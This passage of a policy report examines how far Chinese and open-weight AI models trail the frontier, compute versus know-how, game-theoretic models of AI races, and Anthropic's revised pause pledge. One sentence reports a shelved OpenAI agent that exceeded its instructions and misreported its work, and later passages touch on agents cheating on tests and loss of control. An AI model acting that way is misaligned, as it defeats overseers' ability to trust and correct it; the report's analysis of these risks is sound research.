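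A better test may come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, because copying could at best narrow the gap with the leaders and would hardly let ByteDance overtake them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. His remarks are public only in paraphrase, and a founder might prefer this explanation to a less flattering one. But he had no reason to exaggerate what his competitors gain from American models. If ByteDance falls well behind Chinese rivals that have no more chips or talent than it does, their use of distillation will be a likely reason.

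## How far behind are the followers, and what holds them back?

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models from under two months to about ten months behind the leading American models. The estimates differ mainly because people used different tests and compared different models.

### What the measured lags compare

In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, which customers can use only through a service, by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The commentator scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a statistical model estimates a difficulty *d* and a slope *a* for each test, and a capability *C* for each AI model, so that the expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *d*))). An AI model whose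 capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. This lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests, though a single number can hide that a follower has caught up in coding but not in mathematics.

The lag in months also depends on how the gap in points is converted. The four-month lag corresponded to a gap of eight points. Epoch AI calculates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take almost seven months. The two figures probably differ because the top score rises in jumps, so a follower can match a model from four months ago while the newest one is already far ahead.

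Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports that, as of late 2026, China's best models do about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months. These estimates may rest on many of the same tests, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

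Hacking tests bear more directly on danger. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports its tests of two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The institute also tested them on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders in hacking.

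So the followers were further behind on the long task, which is closer to what agents do. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a real company might have. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. But AISI does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts a newer Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

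Public tests probably make the followers look better than they are, because developers can train on the published questions, even by accident. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. A US government study in May found a similar gap.

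Even for a single model, the estimated lag can depend on the method used. In April, the US government estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed far faster than expected. scaling01 used a provisional score on Epoch AI's index to calculate Kimi K3's lag in several ways.

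| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest American releases on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives most weight to agents' tasks and short coding problems | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Nearest American releases on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Trend lines fitted to Epoch AI's index | 6.1 months |
| Forecast delay before Moonshot or Zhipu matches Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 | 6.6 to 12.5 months |

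Unlike the other rows, the last row forecasts how long a follower will take to reach a level the leader has already reached, which is what people preparing defences need to know. The usual lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. If the leader has just made a big jump, the follower will take longer than that to reach the leader's new level.

Kimi K3 appeared to nearly match the leading American models, but only briefly. A joint British and American government test found it well behind them at hacking, The Decoder reports. By late November, Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

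Lags between releases also leave out the time a leader keeps a model to itself. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. For people who download models, the wait after a release for one they can run may matter more. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. Mozilla estimated a 4.4-month lag in the length of task that models can complete, but its configuration for serving Kimi K3 lists at least 64 specialized chips. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of Mozilla's chart.

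### When a fixed ability becomes cheap

A follower that always stays six months behind the leader can still reach every dangerous level of capability that the leader reached. Judging the risk of misuse therefore also requires knowing when many groups will be able to afford a particular capability, such as an agent that can do a month of expert work. How far ahead the leader is by then hardly matters, except that the leader may have better defences.

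Suppose training that agent costs $100 million today, and better methods make training *r* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, training an equally capable agent costs $100 million / *r*ᵗ. In three years, the cost falls by a factor of 27 if *r* is 3, and by a factor of 216 if *r* is 6.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after three years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
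| Twofold | $12.5 million | 6.6 |
| Threefold | $3.7 million | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | $0.46 million | 2.6 |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times further. The forecasts that Bengio and colleagues cite range from twofold to sixfold, so they differ by four years on when a group with $1 million could train the agent.

Past data leave even more room for disagreement. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient between the earliest and latest parts of their data, or about 3.5 times a year. But in their regression, all of this gain comes from the first half of the period, so the yearly rate may be misleading.

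The same data give much higher rates when based on the smallest model that reaches a fixed score. Among major developers, the compute needed for a low score on a general knowledge test fell fiftyfold in at most two and a half years, or nearly fivefold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 36-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 million agent would cost about $2,000 after three years, which is hard to believe.

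These higher figures apply to a score of only 15%, after adjusting for guessing. They may also leave out some of the compute used. Nvidia made the small model behind the fiftyfold figure by cutting down a larger one and retraining it, and the compute count appears to cover only the retraining. Nobody has shown that the compute needed to train a model that can run a month-long project falls nearly as fast.

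An open-weight release can make these calculations irrelevant. If a follower publishes the weights of a comparable agent six months after the leader builds one, everyone else needs only the chips to run it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leaders' performance within a year. The cost of training therefore matters most for abilities that no developer has released in an open-weight model.

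### Secrets or compute?

A leak of secret methods could bring rivals level with the leader if those methods are mainly what they lack, but it would help them much less if they mainly lack compute. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effects of secret methods and compute using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and estimated its training compute from its size and the amount of training text.

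They then fitted an equation for the score's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between right and wrong answers after an adjustment for guessing:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

By this equation, if one model scores 50%, an otherwise similar model with ten times the compute would score 69%. The period effect reflects methods that everybody has adopted, and the developer effect reflects what one company does better than others. The remainder is specific to the individual model. An effect of size *e* is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(*e*/0.79). Microsoft's effect of 1.41, for example, means that a typical small developer would need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score.

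In the researchers' main estimate, company effects explained 14 to 18% of the differences in performance, though the share reached 34% in some groups of models. For the very best models, the researchers attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They reached this figure by breaking down the scores of two models. Compute accounted for 77% of the score for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

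Between those two models the log-odds rose by about 2.5. Extra compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, shared methods by 0.7 and OpenAI's company effect by 0.3, but GPT-4.5 used its compute poorly by OpenAI's standards, which lowered them by 1.3. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate and may be too high, since it is eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, a large model that came out later. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, compute would still contribute about 2.1 of the 2.5.

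The researchers also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of a single company's range, after adjusting for release date. Some of these models were probably built for purposes that the exam does not test. But if much of the difference comes from trial and error, a rival that stole the company's methods could not count on matching its best results.

The study is less informative about agents. It left out reasoning models because nobody had data on the compute they use while working through a problem. When the researchers added the ten excluded models, progress at the top depended somewhat less on compute, though compute remained the biggest factor. The study also measured performance on exam questions, which are answered in one step, while agents work through many. Its data end in March 2025, and developers have since moved much of their spending to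 reinforcement learning, where skill at designing tasks may count for more. Secrets could therefore matter more for agents than for exam scores, but nobody has repeated the analysis to check.

The company effect also includes more than secrets, since it counts any help from a stronger model's outputs, which is distillation rather than know-how. Know-how also depends on compute. Companies discover what works by running experiments, so a follower with few chips will find fewer secrets of its own. Epoch AI reports that most of the compute AI laboratories pay for goes to experiments.

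### How much compute the followers lack

The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours. China makes up some of the difference by buying, renting and smuggling foreign chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI.

Sources disagree about whether Chinese chips are catching up with American ones. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a podcast guest put the best American chip at about four times the performance of the best Chinese one. He expected Nvidia's chip to be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027, based on both companies' published plans. Epoch AI agrees that Chinese hardware is behind but describes it as catching up. For example, the links between Huawei's chips used to carry less than a tenth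 as much data as Nvidia's. A newer design carries more, but still less than half as much as Nvidia's.

China's lag looks surprisingly short given its sixteenfold disadvantage in compute. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that compute alone should put China about 13 months behind, twice the actual lag. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models, which 80,000 Hours likens to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These estimates are consistent if each fourfold difference in compute adds six and a half months to the lag. A sixteenfold difference then adds 13 months, and the equivalent of four times as many chips removes half of that. ChinaTalk similarly estimates a lag of 13 to 14 months if China could not follow closely behind America, but it also counts other advantages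 of following, such as knowing which methods have already worked.

A follower may need much less training compute than the leader did. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and is within two points of it in Epoch AI's tables. Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right.

Even a follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would need time to use them. Epoch AI assumes a training run of about three months, so training alone could account for much of a lag of four to seven months. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, although Epoch AI expects companies further from the frontier to be able to skip much of the costly experimentation. Either the two companies are trying to invent their own methods, or they still have to work to get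 methods that succeeded elsewhere running.

Anthropic argues that compute rather than talent limits Chinese laboratories, though it has an interest in tighter chip controls. Consistent with this, Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can rent fewer advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach as much as nine months. But American companies have also made distillation harder, so a longer lag alone would not be enough to tell whether chip shortages or limits on distillation had caused it.

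Compute is probably the tighter limit for a large Chinese laboratory trying to match the newest American model, but know-how may matter more for a small group trying to build something the leaders had three years ago. In the example above, threefold yearly gains cut the price of the month-long agent to $3.7 million for a developer with the best methods. A group that uses compute one sixtieth as efficiently, like the typical small developer compared with Microsoft, would pay about $220 million.

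### The bomb as a precedent

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes the best-known case that tacit knowledge slows the spread of a dangerous technology. They interviewed American bomb designers and studied the early nuclear programmes, and found that calculations alone could not settle whether a new design would work. Designers also relied on judgement, which newcomers acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues.

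Nuclear weapons programmes that copied an earlier one still took years. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one. British scientists had worked on the American project, but Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952 to test its own bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the skill could die out, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

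A lack of materials could also explain the Soviet delay in building an atomic bomb. The programme had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. AI developers depend on chips in a similar way, and in both cases it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from missing physical inputs and how much from missing skill.

Tacit knowledge probably protects a leader in AI for less time than it protected a leader in nuclear weapons. Nuclear designers could test only a few bombs to check their judgement, while an AI developer with enough chips can train small models every day and score them at once. AI researchers can also change employers more freely than bomb designers could. Rivals had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Someone who steals a model's weights can also run copies wherever there are chips, whereas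 stealing a bomb yields only one.

The argument about tacit knowledge applies better to making chips. According to 80,000 Hours, only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites the historian Chris Miller's account of a Soviet official who gave engineers a smuggled American microchip and ordered them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that copying kept the Soviet Union permanently in second place. If chipmaking is still that hard to copy, tacit knowledge may hold back AI followers mostly by limiting their compute.

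## Does having more rivals make developers less careful?

A follower can affect the leader's behaviour long before it catches up. Suppose the laboratory with the month-long agent wants to spend four months checking that the agent stays under control. If its nearest rival is two years behind, it can finish the checks and keep most of its lead. But if the rival is only five months behind, the checks would use up most of that lead, and the laboratory may settle for six weeks instead. The rival faces the same pressure and may do even less.

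Several researchers have built mathematical models of such races. In all of the models, hostility between rivals makes developers less careful, and in most cases so does a larger number of rivals. Whether it helps for rivals to know each other's strength depends on the model.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the simplest model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

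A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. If μ is 2, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice that amount. If μ is close to 0, almost any team can win by taking more risk than the others, and all the teams end up taking no precautions.

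Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They do this under three assumptions about what the teams know.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all teams choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *es*, so the expected gain is *es*ε/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

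If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it wins when all the others are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Stronger teams take more precautions, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do, and a team that cuts its precautions slightly overtakes more rivals than it otherwise would. Setting the gain from this cut equal to the loss now gives *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/*A*, where *A* = *en* − *e* + 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

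If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

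Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the chance of a disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/*A* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*A*) if μ < *A*, otherwise *A*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ *e* |

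With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is 0% if the teams know nothing about capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if capabilities are public. Knowledge adds risk here because it can give teams a reason to cut safety. A team that doesn't know its strength has no particular reason to think it is losing. A team that knows it is weak does, and two teams that know they are close have an even stronger reason to cut safety. If both teams know the leader is 0.25 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and has a 75% chance of causing a disaster.

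Total ignorance was easier to imagine in 2013, when researchers did not know how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work, as Armstrong and colleagues remark. In 2026, companies publish test scores but keep their strongest models to themselves, so their situation lies somewhere between private and public information.

### More teams and smaller gaps

The spread of know-how adds teams to the race and makes them more alike. Even without copying, the average gap between the best two teams shrinks as more teams join. The gap is μ/(*n* + 1), where μ is the range of capabilities and *n* is the number of teams. For μ = 2, it is 0.67 with two teams, 0.33 with five and 0.04 with fifty. If followers also copy the leader's methods, μ shrinks too. The table shows both effects, and the effect of lower enmity. All entries start from *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

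| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams | Fifty teams | Five teams, μ halved | Five teams, *e* halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 96% | 80% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 96% | 83% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 96% | 83% | 45% |

Nobody has measured μ or *e*, so the percentages are useful only for comparison. They suggest that going from two teams to five matters a lot, and that what the teams know matters less as the number of teams grows.

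Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust, for instance by sharing technology. But in their model, sharing technology also narrows the gaps in capability between teams, which raises risk. If it halves both enmity and the range of capabilities, the risks for five teams are 60%, 72% and 67%, no better than before. Sharing helps only if it reduces enmity by more than it reduces the range of capabilities.

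More teams mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. With *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. If the same teams knew one another's capabilities, it would rise from about 10% to 22%.

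The exception, where extra rivals reduce risk, applies only to races that were already fairly safe. With *e* = 1, five teams are safer than two only when μ is above about 7.3, and at that point the risk with two teams is already down to 2.5%.

The model also doesn't apply to most of the groups that might one day have the know-how. A criminal gang running a three-year-old agent is dangerous for other reasons, but no leading laboratory will skip a test for fear of losing to it. The relevant *n* is the number of developers with a realistic chance of coming first, which the need for compute keeps small.

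### When the stronger team can lose

In this model the highest score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They consider two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, each again capability minus safety. The first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

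Economists call this a logistic contest function. The number *m* measures the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, a coin toss decides the winner, and as *m* grows, the result approaches the older model, in which the higher score always wins. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 95% if *m* is 6.

Luck makes corner-cutting less worthwhile. When two equally capable states know they are equal, a small cut of ε in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4. The gain is again worth *es* times this, and the loss is ε/2, because each state wins half the time. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = 2/(*em*). With *e* = 0.9, both states take full precautions if *m* is 2, but their safety falls to 0.44 if *m* is 5 and to 0.22 if *m* is 10.

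Whether public information makes a race safer depends on how much luck affects the outcome. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut corners. In a very decisive race, where luck matters little, the harm from close contests outweighs the benefit from uneven ones, as Armstrong and colleagues found for bitter rivals. As luck becomes more important, close rivals quickly become more careful, whereas a state that knows only its own weakness keeps taking risks for longer, so public information becomes safer than private information.

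In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch comes at *m* = 6, but that threshold is specific to the example. They also prove that, for any *m*, the race is at least as safe when states know nothing as when each knows only its own capability.

They illustrate the results with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 America learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. Honest figures would probably have calmed the Americans. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, showed that the two countries were close in space technology. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the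 American satellite as urgent, then sped up the programme.

These cases show how the reasoning might work in practice, but they test it only weakly because the researchers chose them to match the model's predictions. The missile race was also partly a contest over quantity, and its main danger was war rather than a technical accident.

The history of the atomic bomb offers mixed evidence for the model. Fear of a German bomb helped persuade the American government to press on even though the physicist Edward Teller worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere. But the project did not become more careful once Germany was no longer a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, who notes that it went on taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious.

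Nobody has estimated how decisive the race to build AI agents is, meaning how reliably the developer with the most resources wins. The best models depend heavily on compute, which suggests that the richest developer usually wins. But Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency within a single company, which suggests that luck plays a part. Developers' beliefs matter as much as the truth, since a laboratory that thinks the next six months will decide the race has more reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can add to the danger.

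### Laggards who gamble

A state that is behind its rival may deploy a technology before it has learned how to limit the risks. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), it takes this gamble when the rivals are very hostile and it is close enough to have a chance. It waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

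A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the leader succeeds safely if the laggard waits, and that this outcome is worth 1 − *e* to the laggard. If the laggard instead deploys a half-understood agent at once, it wins (worth 1) with probability *w* and causes a disaster (worth 0) with probability *d*. Otherwise, the leader still succeeds. Deploying at once is therefore worth *w* + (1 − *w* − *d*)(1 − *e*), which is better than waiting when *w* × *e* > *d*(1 − *e*).

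Suppose the chance of disaster is 20%. A laggard with a 2% chance of winning gambles only if *e* is above 0.91, which means it regards the leader's success as nearly as bad as a disaster. A laggard with a 40% chance gambles if *e* is above one third.

The result complicates the case against the spread of know-how. In the older model with public information, a smaller gap always makes the leader less careful. But a follower that catches up may also learn to deploy the same agent more safely. If it can now have its 40% chance of winning with a 2% risk of disaster, it no longer needs to accept a 20% risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when a capable and hostile laggard catches up with the leader, the shared risk falls.

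Know-how that turns a hopeless follower into a capable one has the opposite effect, because the follower is now capable enough to gamble. Whether more know-how would make a follower more or less dangerous therefore depends on how far behind it is and what it learns. Chinese laboratories that trail by four to seven months are probably close enough to count as capable followers. If they mostly copy what makes an agent powerful, they will be able to gamble but will lack the knowledge that would make it unnecessary.

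### When safer technology leads to more risk

Better safety methods can also lead people to take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer brings a smaller benefit than expected, or even raises the overall risk.

Suppose a developer with *e* = 0.5 can deploy either a restricted agent, which needs a person's approval for every important step, or an unrestricted one. The figures are again invented. With the restricted agent, the developer has a 50% chance of winning and a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and its rival wins in the remaining 48% of cases. This is worth 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.74. With the unrestricted agent, it has a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which is worth 0.70. The developer therefore chooses the restricted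 agent, and the risk of disaster is 2%.

Safety research then halves the danger of the unrestricted agent to 15%. With this agent, the developer succeeds in 70% of cases and the rival in the remaining 15%. Deploying it is now worth 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.775, so the developer switches to it, which raises the risk to everyone from 2% to 15%. The research would lower the overall risk only if it brought the danger of the unrestricted agent below 2%.

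If *e* is 0.9 instead, the restricted agent is worth about 0.55 and the unrestricted one 0.70 even before the research. The developer is therefore already using the unrestricted agent, and halving its danger cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. So safety research is most likely to help when developers are already taking the risk it reduces.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the models, a developer gives up precautions when it fears that less careful rivals will overtake it. Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing its safety policy in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the earlier version required the company to pause training if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge, arguing that if one developer paused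 while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

The pledge's replacement looks much like the equation *s* = Δ/*e*. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will therefore be as careful as its lead allows, like the leader in the theoretical model. With several rivals only months behind, it may seldom have the clear evidence that the promise requires.

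Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that all those with comparable AI models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. It would delay its own work if necessary. Models of mutual restraint can represent such a promise, but the simplest race models cannot, because each team in them chooses once and cannot respond to the others.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too in its announcement of the new version. It wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company. The announcement quotes a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". These problems would remain even if Anthropic had no competitors. But Firstpost's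 *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" along with the lack of effective regulation.

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post about the change, argued that the old policy had read as unconditional and that making it depend on what others do was a massive change. A company can always explain a weaker promise by pointing to its rivals, and outsiders cannot know what it would have done without them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

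The change affected what Anthropic would do in future more than what it was doing at the time. GovAI, a research centre, had a "rather negative" initial reaction, but its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would also "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which is a weaker commitment than a duty to pause.

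Rivals can also copy precautions. Anthropic hoped its first policy, in 2023, would start a "race to the top", and it writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 without waiting for others, and at a reasonable cost. Anthropic's account of its own influence is hard to check, but the models do not predict such behaviour. They are consistent with its worry that the same approach would fail if safeguards were so expensive that it lost the lead.

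OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is another sign that competition does not remove all caution. The sign is ambiguous because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to shelve it.

### What experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to 2030 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. One risk was competitive dynamics, which the survey described as developers or states rushing AI systems into use for strategic or economic advantage.

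The experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 on average, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). This put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe if organizations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to civil rights or democracy.

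The estimate fell by ten percentage points to about 7% when experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, one of the largest drops for any risk. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by the same amount, but only to 12%. The experts may think that racing is relatively easy to restrain, although Saeri and colleagues point out that estimates that start high have more room to fall. The survey did not specify any countermeasures, so each expert could imagine different ones.

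The researchers see a collective-action problem in these answers. A developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the full competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. Anthropic gave this reasoning for its new policy.

The study is better evidence of experts' concern about racing than of racing's effects. Its description of competitive dynamics already stated that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the study did not test that claim. It also did not compare the risk from five rivals with the risk from two. The researchers stress that the percentages summarize beliefs rather than measured frequencies. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers.

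### What the models leave out

The models treat a race as having one winner and one finish line, whereas the race to build AI agents has many stages. A follower that loses one stage still builds a comparable agent some months later, and may lose control of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a version in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk. The states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own care but gets only part of the benefit. Each takes half the precautions it would take if only the winner's mattered, assuming that the states know nothing about their capabilities, that *e* is 1, and that both contribute equally to the risk. This result doesn't hold if the race was too gentle for anyone to cut corners.

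The only disaster in these models is an accident. If the winner's agent works perfectly, the outcome counts as a success, even if the winner then seizes power or attacks its rivals. Advice based on these models to reduce the number of teams therefore addresses loss of control, but not the danger of only one team having a controllable agent.

Enmity is a fixed number in most of the analysis, but it depends partly on what the teams expect the winner to do. If the teams doubted that a lead would be decisive, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do, their enmity would be lower and they would have less reason to cut corners.

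Some control methods, such as those that stop agents from cheating on their tests, also make agents more useful, whereas in models of racing, safety always slows developers down. Competition might encourage this kind of work but discourage slow tests for rare failures, which customers cannot see. A developer could therefore look increasingly careful to everyday users while neglecting the precautions that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

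In the models, each team has to discover its own precautions, and capabilities are either public or private by assumption. Real developers can publish their precautions and choose what to reveal about their capabilities.

The number of teams is also fixed. In practice, new developers can enter when know-how makes agents cheaper to build, and others can drop out when a leader pulls far enough ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme, which a model with a fixed set of racers cannot explain.

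## Can secrecy and export limits contain the know-how, and at what cost?

Secrecy and export limits can slow the spread of know-how, but none of the measures in use in 2026 looks able to stop it. The delay depends partly on what a developer hides. The laboratory with the month-long agent could hide how it built the agent, secure the weights, or conceal that the agent exists. If it sells the agent but guards its methods and weights, rivals will find the agent harder to copy, but everyone can see what it does. Keeping the agent's existence secret would hide it from rivals, but would also prevent governments and the public from preparing for it.

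| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding papers | Rivals learning a method by reading about it | Rediscovery, gossip and hiring |
| Trade-secret law | A departing engineer taking code to a rival | Skill, experience and independent invention |
| Computer security | Theft of weights and, less reliably, of documents | Determined operations by the most capable states |
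| Limits on releasing weights | Free copies of the models they cover | Releases by developers elsewhere |
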